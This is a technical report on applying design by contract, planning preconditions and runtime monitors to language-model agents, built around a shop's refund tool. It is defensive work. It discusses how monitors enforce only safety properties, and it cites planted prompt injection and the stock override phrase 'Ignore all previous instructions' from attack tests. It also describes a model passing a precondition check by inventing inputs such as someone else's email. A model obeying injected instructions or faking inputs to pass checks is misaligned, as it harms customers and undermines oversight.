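# Design by contract, planning preconditions and runtime verification for language-model agents

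## What do preconditions guarantee in software and in planning?

A precondition is a condition that must hold before an action or a routine runs. Programmers have attached preconditions to code since the late 1960s. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions leading to a goal, have used them for about as long to describe what a robot or a program can do. In a third field, runtime verification, researchers build programs that check such conditions while another program runs. Now that language models operate software on people's behalf, engineers borrow from all three fields, mostly to keep a model from doing things it should not.

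A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it repeatedly choose actions and shows it the result of each one. An action is usually a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The trace is the ordered record of calls, results and incoming messages. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) points out that a model's reasoning has outside effects only through the calls it issues, which makes the call an obvious place for a check.

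The running example in this report is an online shop whose customer-service agent has a tool `refund(order, amount, method)`. The shop's rules allow a refund only if the agent has identified the customer, the customer owns the order, the order's status is "delivered", and the money goes back to the original payment method or to a gift card. These rules follow *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline under a written policy. In that test, the shop agent has to find the customer's account from an email address, or from a name and zip code, even if the customer has already supplied a user ID. It also has to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it.

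### Contracts between a routine and its caller

*An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced a notation that ties a precondition to a program and its result. Hoare wrote P {Q} R, but later authors moved the braces, and the usual form is now {P} C {Q}, where C is a command, P its precondition and Q its postcondition. The triple means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. Hoare's rules give no basis for proving that C finishes, so a refund routine that hangs forever satisfies any triple. The triple also puts no requirement on C if P is false at the start.

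The rules allow calculation. For a statement to hold after the assignment x := f, the same statement with f in place of x must have held before it. Suppose the core of the refund routine is one line that adds the amount to a running total, and the shop wants the total never to exceed what the customer paid. Substitution gives

{refunded + amount ≤ paid} refunded := refunded + amount {refunded ≤ paid}

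If the customer paid $54 and has already been refunded $20, a further refund of $34 meets the precondition and $35 does not. Working backwards from the desired result revealed this precondition, which is missing from the shop's written rules above because they contain nothing about the amount.

Two more of Hoare's rules matter for agents. Under the rule of composition, if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. For example, a routine whose postcondition is "the customer is identified" can run before one that has this as its precondition. Under the rule of iteration, if every pass through a loop preserves a condition, the condition still holds after any number of passes. An agent is a loop in which nobody can predict the next call. If each tool preserves "refunded ≤ paid" whatever arguments it receives, the inequality still holds after every call in the session, and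 establishing this requires no knowledge of the model. A condition that holds before and after every operation is called an invariant.

Hoare wanted proofs. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, made the same ingredients into a way of designing software, which the programming language Eiffel supports directly. Meyer's model is a commercial contract. A client in Paris hands a courier a parcel of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pays 100 francs; the courier delivers it within four hours. One side's obligation is the other side's benefit. For the refund tool the contract comes out like this:

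| | Obligation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Supply an identified customer who owns the order, a delivered order, an allowed payment method and an amount within what remains | The customer gets the money and the order's record shows it |
| Refund routine | Pay the money and update the record | No need to deal with strangers, undelivered orders or excessive amounts |

Under the contract in the table, a false precondition is a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition is a bug in the routine. The bottom-right cell surprises people because the routine has no obligations when the precondition fails, just as the courier has none when given a 9 kg parcel. The routine may crash or send the money to the wrong account without breaking the contract.

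Meyer drew a rule from this that he called absolute: a condition goes either in the precondition or in an `if` inside the routine, never in both. He was arguing against defensive programming, the habit of testing conditions everywhere in case someone else forgot. Meyer argues that each redundant test adds software that can itself go wrong and so invites further tests, and that complexity is the worst enemy of reliability. A caller must guarantee the precondition but doesn't have to test it if the previous call's postcondition already implies it. The rule could still leave every caller repeating the same check. If all callers handle the bad case in the same way, Meyer says, the contract demands too much of them and the routine should handle it instead. If they handle it differently, only the caller knows what to do, so the callers would need the test anyway.

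Eiffel can check contracts while a program runs, but Meyer treats this mainly as a debugging aid. By default, it checks only preconditions, on the reasoning that any errors are probably in the new application rather than in the released library it calls. A failed check raises an exception because it means someone has made a mistake. Newer languages also treat contract failure as a sign of a bug rather than an expected event. Under the D Language Foundation's *Contract Programming* rules, a false contract means that the program has presumably entered an undefined state.

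### Action models in planning

Planning starts from the other end. Instead of asking whether a given program respects its preconditions, a planner uses preconditions to find the program. STRIPS, a planner written for a mobile robot around 1970, set the pattern. A state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. An action a is applicable in a state s when its precondition holds in s, and the next state is then

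s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Facts on neither list stay as they were.

The standard notation for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a planning competition. In the manual, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, dropped the separate delete list: an author deletes a fact by writing `not` in front of it among the effects. The refund tool looks like this:

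```
(define (domain shop)
  (:requirements :strips :typing :disjunctive-preconditions)
  (:types customer order method)
  (:predicates
    (identified ?c - customer)
    (owns ?c - customer ?o - order)
    (delivered ?o - order)
    (paid-with ?o - order ?m - method)
    (gift-card ?c - customer ?m - method)
    (refunded ?o - order ?m - method))
  (:action refund
    :parameters (?c - customer ?o - order ?m - method)
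    :precondition (and (identified ?c)
                       (owns ?c ?o)
                       (delivered ?o)
                       (or (paid-with ?o ?m)
                           (gift-card ?c ?m)))
    :effect (and (refunded ?o ?m)
                 (not (delivered ?o)))))
```

Names that start with a question mark are variables. The `or` needs the third requirement flag because many planners cannot handle alternatives in a precondition. The action omits the amount because this simple subset of PDDL has no numbers. It includes the customer as an explicit parameter, though the tool itself takes no such argument.

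Now take a state with two customers, of whom the agent has identified only Ana:

s₀ = { identified(ana), owns(ana, o1), delivered(o1), paid-with(o1, visa), gift-card(ana, g1), owns(ben, o2), delivered(o2), paid-with(o2, paypal) }

Is refund(ana, o1, visa) applicable? Ana is identified and owns o1, o1 is delivered, and the `or` holds through its first branch. So the planner deletes delivered(o1), adds refunded(o1, visa) and leaves the other seven facts alone:

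s₁ = { identified(ana), owns(ana, o1), paid-with(o1, visa), gift-card(ana, g1), owns(ben, o2), delivered(o2), paid-with(o2, paypal), refunded(o1, visa) }

In s₁, a second refund of o1 to Ana's gift card is no longer applicable because delivered(o1) is no longer in the set. Similarly, a return in τ-bench's shop changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested". Ana cannot get Ben's money because owns(ana, o2) is not in the set, and Ben cannot get it until some other action adds identified(ben).

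A plan is a chain of such steps. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) gives the standard definition, in which the first action's preconditions hold in the initial state, each later action's preconditions hold in the state that the previous action produces, and the goal holds at the end. This is Hoare's rule of composition again, except that the planner has to find the commands. In Meyer's terms, a planner is the ideal caller because its search never produces an action whose precondition is false, so the preconditions need no separate check.

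In planning, the guarantee applies only to the model. A plan that is valid in the PDDL file works in the real environment only if the file matches that environment, and no author can list every condition a real action depends on.

### What is possible and what is permitted

Ghallab and colleagues intended PDDL to express the "physics" of a domain, that is, which actions are possible and what they do. In that sense a precondition is a fact about the world. In their example, a briefcase must be at a place before anyone can carry it away from there. The refund file above also includes a shop policy as a precondition. The shop forbids refunding a customer whom nobody has identified, though nothing about its database makes such a refund impossible.

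Yao and colleagues print the code of a closely related tool, which exchanges delivered items. The code returns an error unless the order exists and has the status "delivered", the replacement items are available and of the same product, and the payment method is in the profile of the order's owner, with enough balance if it is a gift card. It has no argument for the person in the conversation, so it cannot check that this person is the owner, that the agent identified anyone, or that anyone agreed to the exchange. Those conditions exist only in the written policy. The airline half of the benchmark leaves more to the written policy, which bars changes to the flights of basic economy tickets and sets detailed rules for cancellation. It includes a warning to the agent that the API does not check these rules, so the agent can make a cancellation that the policy forbids.

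Even "delivered" is not strictly a physical limit, since a call to exchange an undelivered order does run, but returns an error and changes nothing. PDDL can represent this with a conditional effect. In the briefcase example, an agent may try to put an object into a briefcase that is somewhere else, and the action is legal but has no effect. If the condition were a precondition instead, the action could not occur. The difference hardly matters for finding plans, but it matters a good deal for working out what could go wrong. Under the PDDL file, money can never reach a stranger, because unauthorised refunds are treated as impossible. In the actual shop, it can if the agent makes a mistake.

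It is cleaner to use preconditions to describe what the tools will really do and to state permissions separately. PDDL originally had a place for permissions, since the 1998 language included an optional section for safety constraints. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, the planning community's own list of the language's versions, the subset for the 2000 competition left that section out, along with other features that had not come up at the competition. Many people who write action models have since put permissions into preconditions because they had nowhere better to put them. This works as long as everyone remembers which conditions the world enforces and which ones someone has to enforce.

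### Monitors and what they can enforce

Identification also differs from delivery in that it concerns the past. The database shows the order's current status, but it may not record whether the customer said yes before the refund. Yao and colleagues score agents by comparing the final database with the correct one, which misses any breach that is visible only in the trace. They concede that an agent could violate the policy by issuing a return without confirmation and still earn full marks.

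Runtime verification checks traces. An engineer writes a specification, a formal statement of the requirement, and a monitor reads the trace step by step and reports whether the specification holds. The specification is often a formula of temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators about order in time: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). "No refund without earlier identification" becomes

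(¬refund U identify) ∨ G ¬refund

Either no refund occurs until an identification occurs, or no refund ever occurs. "Identify" must mean a successful lookup, because a failed lookup does not confirm who the customer is.

While a trace is still growing, a formula that is false now may become true later. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts: true for now, false for now, permanently true and permanently false. A permanent verdict holds whatever happens next. The table follows one session under the identification rule and a second rule, G(refund → F email), which requires a confirmation email after every refund.

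| Trace so far | No refund before identification | An email follows every refund |
|---|---|---|
| look up order | holds for now | holds for now |
| look up order, identify | holds for good | holds for now |
| look up order, identify, refund | holds for good | fails for now |
| look up order, identify, refund, email | holds for good | holds for now |
| look up order, refund | fails for good | fails for now |

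In the second line, "holds for good" is correct for the formula but wrong for the shop, because identifying Ana satisfies the formula even if the agent then refunds Ben's order. The monitor needs a separate copy of the rule for each customer. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives the general result that no monitor can be exact if it can't distinguish two histories that require different answers. Without a task label, for example, a monitor can't distinguish approval for one task from approval for another.

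The first rule in the table, "No refund before identification", is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. Any violation can be traced to a specific step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. The second rule, "An email follows every refund", is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. This rule can't be irreparably broken while the session is still running, because the email could still be sent. It is violated only if the session ends before that happens.

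This division determines what a monitor can enforce, as opposed to report. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism can use only the steps so far. If those steps would be unacceptable as a complete run, the monitor must halt the program immediately, even if some continuation would have made the run acceptable, because the program might stop at that point. Every rejection must also come after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, and Schneider concludes that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties.

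Schneider gives the example of a seller who takes payment for a service. Once the customer has paid, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, since the seller can simply stop. Similarly, a monitor can block every wrongful refund by the refund agent, and it can even block all other actions while a rightful refund is outstanding, but if the agent ends the conversation, the customer gets no money. A mechanism that can insert its own actions avoids part of this limit. For example, the surrounding program could send the confirmation email itself after each refund, so the email would no longer depend on the agent.

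Even some safety properties cannot be enforced. "No customer waits more than an hour" is a safety property because any violation occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the violation, since time still passes. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a monitor can block from those that it can only observe.

A monitor can enforce a safety rule by enforcing a stricter one, and the strictest rule forbids everything. For example, a shop that never pays refunds complies with "no refund without identification". Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid runs that the original one allows, possibly with serious consequences. A proof that no violation gets past the monitor therefore does not rule out over-blocking, the refusal of legitimate actions.

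### When the caller is a language model

Meyer describes a fully spelled-out contract as one between honest parties, and the assumption of honesty matters. A programmer reads the precondition of `refund`, writes calling code that respects it, and can expect that code to behave the same way tomorrow. If testing reveals a violation, the programmer finds and fixes the faulty line.

None of this carries over to a model that picks the tool and its arguments during the conversation, because there is no faulty line of code to fix. The model also reads whatever the customer types, and the customer may have a reason to pretend to be Ben. Some fraction of calls will therefore always have a false precondition, which can no longer be treated as a sign of a bug that someone will fix before release.

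Meyer's own account already contains the remedy. Assertions are for conditions that hold unless somebody has blundered; for cases that are special but expected, Meyer prescribes an ordinary `if` in the routine. Bad calls from a language model are expected cases. The exchange tool in τ-bench handles an undelivered order in just this way, with a test and an error message. The precondition has become a guard: a test that the tool, or a gate in front of the tool, performs for itself, and that refuses the call when the condition is false. In Hoare's notation the change is from

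{conditions hold} refund {customer has the money}

to

{true} guarded refund {customer has the money if the conditions held; otherwise nothing has changed}

The tool is now solely responsible for checking the precondition. Meyer's warning against double checking still partly applies. If the rule is also in the model's instructions, as it usually is, the shop has to maintain two versions, which can become inconsistent. Keeping both still seems worthwhile, because the instructions reduce the number of refused calls and the guard blocks the invalid calls that remain.

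What the guard can guarantee depends on the system around it. Schneider lists three assumptions: the monitor can stop the program, it receives every relevant step, and the program cannot tamper with it. The second assumption is easy to get wrong, because a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that its author thought of. Ferrando restates the conditions for agents. Every effect must pass through a gate, the gate must reject every candidate that would break the rule, a rejection must block the action, and nothing may intervene between the check and the effect. If these conditions hold, each completed step keeps the history within the rule, and by induction so does the whole session. The last condition addresses a problem that Meyer had noticed in concurrent programs, where one process checks that a queue has room and another fills it before the first can act. Similarly,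 two agents can both check that an order has not been refunded, and then both refund it. Ferrando adds that a model's statement that somebody approved an action is not evidence of approval, so the guard must get its facts from another source.

A refusal also has to leave the session in a usable state. If the specification is "the agent never requests a refund before identification", one blocked attempt violates it permanently. A gate that blocks whenever its specification is violated will then refuse every later call, including a refund requested after proper identification. Ferrando separates attempts from completed effects. The gate checks only whether the current request is permissible given what has actually happened, while a separate audit monitor records the failed attempt. The simpler-looking alternative, wiping the monitor's memory after each refusal, can also erase the identification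 on which the next refund depends.

A guard relieves the model only of its duties as a caller. The model is also a supplier to the customer, who is entitled to a correct account of the return rules and a sensible decision when those rules leave room for judgment. A check that runs before `refund` cannot guarantee either.

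## Can a contract bind a component that complies only some of the time?

Suppose the shop uses a language model to write the message that tells customers whether they can return an item. The message should give the right deadline and promise nothing the shop doesn't offer. If ordinary code copied the deadline from a table into a template, a programmer could prove both properties with Hoare's rules. But the rule for assignment needs an expression to substitute, and a model call doesn't provide one, because the reply depends on billions of parameters and usually on a random draw. The postcondition is therefore guaranteed only in runs where something checks it, and only if the check is correct.

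The surrounding program can state a required property in the prompt, check the reply for it in code, or make it impossible for the model to violate it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) ranks these measures in that order, from weakest to strongest.

### A contract around a single call

Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, describes a software layer that puts a contract around every model call ("DbC" is design by contract). The programmer declares one data type for the input and another for the output. For the return message, the output type could have the fields `order`, `deadline` and `text`, each with a description in ordinary language that the layer passes on to the model. The programmer also writes two functions, `pre` and `post`, which either return true or raise an error explaining what is wrong. A call then goes through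 these steps:

1. The layer checks the input against its type.
2. It runs `pre` on the input. If this fails and the programmer has allowed repairs, the model tries to correct the input.
3. The program can transform the input, for example by adding the order's record.
4. The model generates an output of the declared type.
5. The layer runs `post` on the output. If this fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, seeing the errors from all earlier attempts so that it doesn't go round in circles.

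The programmer limits the number of attempts. When they run out, the layer runs the program's `forward` method, just as it does after a success, and that method can return either a safe default or the raw, unverified output. Leoveanu-Condrei describes this as degrading "from verified to best-effort behavior". Eiffel would raise an exception here, but this program continues, so the programmer has to test a flag to learn whether the postcondition holds. Continuing is reasonable when the output is a summary. For a message that promises money, the default should be harmless, such as handing the conversation to a person, and if the programmer forgets to test the flag, the program will treat output that failed verification as if it had passed.

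Repairing inputs is riskier than repairing outputs. The model fills in or corrects fields until they all pass. Leoveanu-Condrei's example of a valid repair is "an extracted email or default value". If the precondition is that the request contains the customer's email address, the model can pass the check by supplying an address, possibly somebody else's. This repair makes the input look valid without making the precondition true, which Meyer required the caller to do.

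### Are two agents with the same contract interchangeable?

Leoveanu-Condrei claims that two agents satisfying the same contracts are functionally equivalent with respect to those contracts, and differ only in cost, how often they succeed and how demanding a contract they could meet. Writing as futurisold in *Taming Uncertainty*, the same author adds that a developer could replace one model with another, or with a rule-based system, and the application should keep working.

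The example contract in that post is a good test of the claim. A model extracts relationships between entities from the terms of service of the social network X. The precondition always returns true. The postcondition returns true if the model found nothing, and otherwise checks that the confidence score the model itself gave each relationship is above a threshold.

A program that returns nothing for every document therefore satisfies the contract every time. So does a model that invents relationships and gives each one a confidence of 0.99. A careful extractor sometimes reports low confidence and fails the contract, so its success rate is lower than theirs.

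With its qualification, the claim is close to a tautology, since it covers only the checks that the agents already pass. Swapping one agent for another is safe only if the contract includes everything the rest of the application relies on. Even then, an average can hide important differences. Two models may both succeed 90% of the time, but one may fail at random and the other when customers write in Spanish.

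### What retries add

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.8 and three attempts, that is 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992, so the failure rate falls from one in five to one in 125. This calculation assumes that failures are independent and the check never errs. The table shows how the result changes when one of these assumptions fails, for the same model with an average success rate of 0.8.

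| Situation | Correct result within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, perfect check | 0.992 |
| Half of inputs always succeed, half succeed 60% of the time | 0.968 |
| 80% of inputs always succeed, 20% never do | 0.800 |
| Independent failures, check accepts half of all wrong outputs | 0.888 |

A failed first attempt usually suggests that the input is hard, so the second and third rows are more realistic than the first. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, and on many of them the model found the correct answer only rarely. An error message can make a retry more likely to succeed if it gives the model new information.

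Switching to a different model is of limited help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect check could have selected a correct answer that often. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

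In the table's last row, each attempt has an 80% chance of producing a correct output that passes, a 10% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, and a 10% chance of being rejected. After three attempts, the program has accepted a wrong output in 11.1% of cases and has no accepted output in 0.1%. Its log records a 99.9% success rate for the contract. Leoveanu-Condrei estimates success the same way, as the share of runs in which every check passes, so a weak check raises the measured success rate as well as the number of wrong outputs accepted.

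More attempts would hardly help. If f is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, the chance of a correct result cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)f), which is 0.889 here. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that any checker with false positives imposes such a ceiling. With the same check, the ceiling falls to one third on a hard input with p = 0.2, and hard inputs trigger the most retries.

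All this applies to calls that only produce text. If a refund request times out, retrying may pay the customer twice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts such blind retries with reconciliation, in which the program treats the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence of what happened.

### What chains lose

Hoare's rule of composition combines two valid triples into a third that is also valid, but probabilistic guarantees weaken as components are chained. If three components each meet their contracts 95% of the time, and do so independently, all three comply in 0.95³ ≈ 86% of runs. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, Bhardwaj (2026) calculates a probability of 0.71 for a chain of five agents that each comply with probability 0.95, with four handoffs that each succeed with probability 0.98.

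Correlated failures make retries less useful, because a retry is then likely to fail too, but they help a chain, which needs every component to succeed and so loses fewer sessions when failures overlap. For the three components, the joint success rate lies between 0.85, if their failures never overlap, and 0.95, if they always do. Bhardwaj warns that the product of the success rates is too optimistic when agents share a model, but correctly calls it conservative under positive correlation in an appendix to the same paper. The product is too optimistic when one agent's output meets its contract but is harder for the next agent to handle than the inputs that agent was tested on. A follow-up, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), aims to certify chains without assuming independence.

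Contracts may still prevent misunderstandings between agents. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) gave each agent in a programming team a list of the documents it must receive and deliver. With one model, failures on small coding tasks fell from 112 to 34. The system also added structured messages and checks between stages, and no experiment separated their effects from those of the contracts.

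### Contracts for whole sessions

Bhardwaj's framework covers a whole session rather than a single call. A contract is a tuple C = (P, I, G, R):

- P contains preconditions on the state in which the session starts.
- I contains invariants, which apply to every state.
- G contains governance rules, which apply to every action, such as a spending limit.
- R is the recovery mechanism, which maps a violated constraint and the current state to corrective actions.

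The tuple has no separate element for postconditions. Bhardwaj defines an agent's postcondition as the set of final states that satisfy its invariants, so meeting it is weak evidence that the agent has done its job.

Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft constraints. An agent breaches the contract if it violates a hard constraint even once, but it may violate a soft one for a while if it recovers. For the shop, "never reveal another customer's address" would be a hard constraint and "keep a professional tone" a soft one.

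An agent then (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of a given length if, provided that the preconditions hold at the start, it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. Every hard constraint must hold at every step, and whenever the share of satisfied soft constraints drops below 1 − δ, it must return to at least that level within k steps. For example, with ten soft constraints, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft constraint indefinitely, but if it breaks two at step 5, it must repair at least one by step 8.

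An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps completes them all without a violation only 37% of the time. Bhardwaj shows that if recovery repairs 95% of violations, at least 95% of sessions have no unrepaired violation. The chance of a session with no violations at all is still 37%. This hardly matters when the violation is one of tone, because an apology and a better next message may be enough. It matters when the agent refunds the wrong person, because the money has left the shop's account before recovery begins.

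### The drift bound

Bhardwaj also gives each agent a drift score D between 0 and 1. It combines the share of constraints the agent is violating with the difference between its recent mix of actions and a reference mix. The theory assumes that drift follows the equation

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

α is the rate at which behaviour drifts from the contract, γ is the strength of the correction, and σ dW is random noise. Because the correction grows with D, drift settles around D* = α/γ. With α = 0.02 per turn and γ = 0.2, that level is 0.1, where the agent drifts by 0.02 a turn and the correction removes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Noise keeps D moving around this level. If σ = 0.03, the chance that D is above 0.2 is at most 11% by the theorem. The "bound" α/γ is therefore a long-run average, which D can exceed. Bhardwaj states the result for γ > α, but that condition only guarantees an average below 1,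 which is already the maximum score.

The theorem is standard mathematics for any process that follows the equation, but whether agents follow it is an empirical question. For the theorem to apply, the rates must stay constant, the correction must be proportional to the drift, and the session must be long enough for the agent to approach its long-run level. In the example, an agent that starts at zero covers 70% of the distance to that level in six turns and 91% in twelve.

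Bhardwaj's data fit this poorly. In 12-turn sessions, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then climbed to 0.169. The other three models also drifted more in the second half, when drift should level off according to the equation. Turning recovery off should have increased drift, since recovery is supposed to supply γ. But in a separate experiment on four models, mean drift was identical to three decimals with and without recovery, which is strange for independently sampled sessions under any theory.

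### What 1,980 sessions measured

The evaluation comprises 1,980 sessions in four experiments, all with an agent that gives financial advice. Only the main experiment, with 420 sessions of six turns each, used all seven models. It compared two conditions:

| | With contract | Without contract |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | Yes | No |
| Checks during the session | Every turn | None |
| Response to a soft violation | One new attempt | None |
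| Soft violations per session, by model | 5.23 to 6.83 | 0 to 0.30, found afterwards |
| Mean soft compliance | 0.829 | 0.982 |
| Mean hard compliance | 0.973 | 0.961 |

Bhardwaj's headline result is that agents with contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, while the baseline, which had no means of detecting any, detected none. When Bhardwaj later replayed the baseline transcripts through the same evaluator, it found almost no soft violations, so by that measure the agents without a contract behaved better.

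Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect and compares the contract to a test suite that reveals existing bugs. But the replay applied the same checks to the baseline and found hardly any violations. Either the contract made the agents break more soft rules, or the evaluator treats live sessions differently from replayed ones. The figures for GPT-5.2 give some support to the second explanation. Its mean of 6.07 violations and very large effect size are consistent with 28 sessions with exactly six violations and two with seven. That would be almost exactly one violation per turn, which looks more like a rule that always fails than like variation in the model's behaviour.

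The hard constraints allow a fairer comparison. Mistral Large 3 improved from 0.838 to 0.882 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.914 to 0.946, while the other five models showed no significant difference. The software only logged hard violations, without blocking or repairing them, so the improvement most likely came from having the rules in these agents' prompts. The scores are average shares of constraints satisfied, not the p in the definition. A single hard violation is a breach, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.93 per session with the contract.

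### Budgets, which the program can count

Contracts bind more firmly when compliance doesn't depend on the model. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The paper's contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and conditions for termination. The surrounding program counts the agent's tokens (the units in which models process text), calls and rounds, and stops the agent when it reaches a limit. An agent that delegates work must divide its own budget among its helpers, so their shares can never total more than it has.

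In a test on 70 programming problems, a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds cut average token use by 90% compared with a limit of six rounds and no token budget. The agents solved 37 problems instead of 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Token limits aren't exact, because the program can count the tokens used by a model call only after the call ends. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 before the program stopped it.

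### Contracts as a standard for testing

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, uses contracts mainly as versioned documents. A team tests every release against them, including releases it has to make because a provider is retiring a model. A contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes, so a correct refund and a justified refusal can both pass. It also distinguishes missing evidence from a negative finding. In Song's example, a program has to supply 600 kW from two sites, but one has 400 kW available and the other has no record. Code that treats the missing record as zero reports a 200 kW shortage, whereas the contract requires the program to report insufficient evidence.

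For release decisions, Song borrows a measure called pass^k from τ-bench, under which an agent passes a test case only if it succeeds in all k trials. With k = 5, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, independently, has a 77% chance of passing a case, although it is almost certain to succeed at least once. Song requires a perfect score on safety rules, but an agent with a 3% failure rate would still get through 100 trials (20 cases with five trials each) without a failure about 5% of the time. Song also counts unnecessary refusals, so that an agent can't pass by handing everything to a person. The paper has no experiment with a language model. One of its two examples was executed, using ordinary code, and the other uses numbers that Song made up to illustrate the method.

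Such tests let a team compare two models under the same rules, notice when an update makes things worse, and decide where a retry is worthwhile. The number of sessions needed depends on the question. Bhardwaj calculates that estimating a compliance rate to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 sessions, and that a sequential test can distinguish a 95% rate from a 90% rate in roughly 160. A sequential test needs fewer sessions because it stops as soon as the evidence suffices.

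### When the customer is an adversary

These probabilities all describe the customers in the test, whereas an attacker chooses the input. If an agent wrongly promises a refund in 1% of conversations, someone who opens 100 conversations has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong promise, assuming independence. Retries now help the attacker, who can also reuse any wording that worked. The failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%, even though the average across all customers has barely changed.

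Bhardwaj tested agents under attack in 720 sessions on four models. The attacks included stock phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions", and average hard compliance afterwards ranged from 0.911 to 1.000. This shows how the models respond to those phrases, but an attacker who reads the replies and adapts would be a harder test. A value of p measured on other people's conversations doesn't limit what such an attacker can achieve. By contrast, if code in front of the refund tool looks up whether the order was delivered, the answer doesn't depend on what the customer typed.

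## Do deployed agents enforce the conditions they depend on?

In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (October 2026), Shihao Weng and colleagues examined the code of 40 popular open-source agents to find out how often developers write checks like the lookup before the refund tool, and whether those checks are good enough. The agents include the coding tools Codex and Gemini CLI, research assistants, programs that operate a web browser, and a financial trading system. Together they contain 13.4 million lines of code.

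The study examines the 496 call sites in the 40 agents. A call site is a place where a program builds a request, sends it to a model and acts on the reply. One reply can contain several results with different uses, so the researchers split the replies into 917 outputs and traced each one to the code that uses it. Of these outputs, 48% can decide which code runs next or can run as code themselves, and 73% of that group take effect without a person seeing them first. Many are choices from a short list, such as which tool to call, but 40% are free text. In a research agent called STORM, model outputs feed into later calls in chains of up to 12 calls, so an early mistake can influence a much later decision.

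### Three levels of assurance

Weng and colleagues turn the three measures from the previous section (asking in the prompt, checking in code and making a violation impossible) into assurance levels for each constraint. The levels differ in what can break the constraint:

- **Prompt-only.** If a prompt tells the shop's agent to refund only delivered orders and nothing verifies that it does, a model error can break the constraint, and so can an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web page or file.
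- **Code-checked.** The program rejects or repairs a bad value, as when the refund tool looks up the order's status. According to the study, only a bug in the check can break this.
- **Capability-bound.** The agent has no means of breaking the constraint. If the refund tool had no `method` argument and always paid the original card, no reply could send the money elsewhere.

Even the highest level depends on correct configuration. The *Policy engine* page of Gemini CLI's documentation says that a rule denying a tool outright also hides it from the model, which makes the restriction capability-bound. It also warns that an underscore in the name of an external tool server can make security rules fail silently.

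The researchers found 5,017 constraints in the 40 agents. Code checks 70.5% of them, another 7.6% are capability-bound, and the rest are prompt-only. Among constraints on the request itself, such as instructions and output formats, 67% are prompt-only. Code cannot verify some of these, such as an instruction to reason carefully, but 268 of the prompt-only constraints concern only format, which code can always check. For example, the trading system TradingAgents prompts a model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but verifies only that the reply contains a tool call.

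A simple remedy for format problems is to request structured output, a reply that must follow a fixed schema, but only 19 of the 40 agents do this anywhere. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the absence of structured output among nine poor practices in code that calls models. The paper's automatic detector found at least one of the nine in 73.5% of 692 open-source projects.

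Capability-bound constraints are slightly rarer at the riskiest call sites, those whose outputs reach decisions (6.7%), than at the others (9.8%).

### Deriving a contract without seeing the code

These figures describe the constraints that exist. To find missing ones, the researchers needed a standard that didn't come from the code. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) likewise says of specifications in general that inferring "what the code should do is what it does" would be useless or harmful. An analyst who reads the code first also tends to overlook whatever its programmers overlooked.

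Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and controlled what each could see:

1. The first agent reads the code and describes what the call is for, what goes in and how the program uses the result. Every statement must stay true if someone replaces the current prompt, parser and checks.
2. The second sees only this description and derives the expected contract. It may include a constraint only if it can give an example of a failure that would otherwise be possible, if the constraint rejects no legitimate reply, and if the other constraints don't already imply it.
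3. The third sees only the code and lists the constraints that the program actually enforces, citing the relevant lines. This is the implemented contract.
4. The fourth compares the two. An expected constraint counts as satisfied only if the program enforces it at the right stage, at the required assurance level and on every path through the code.

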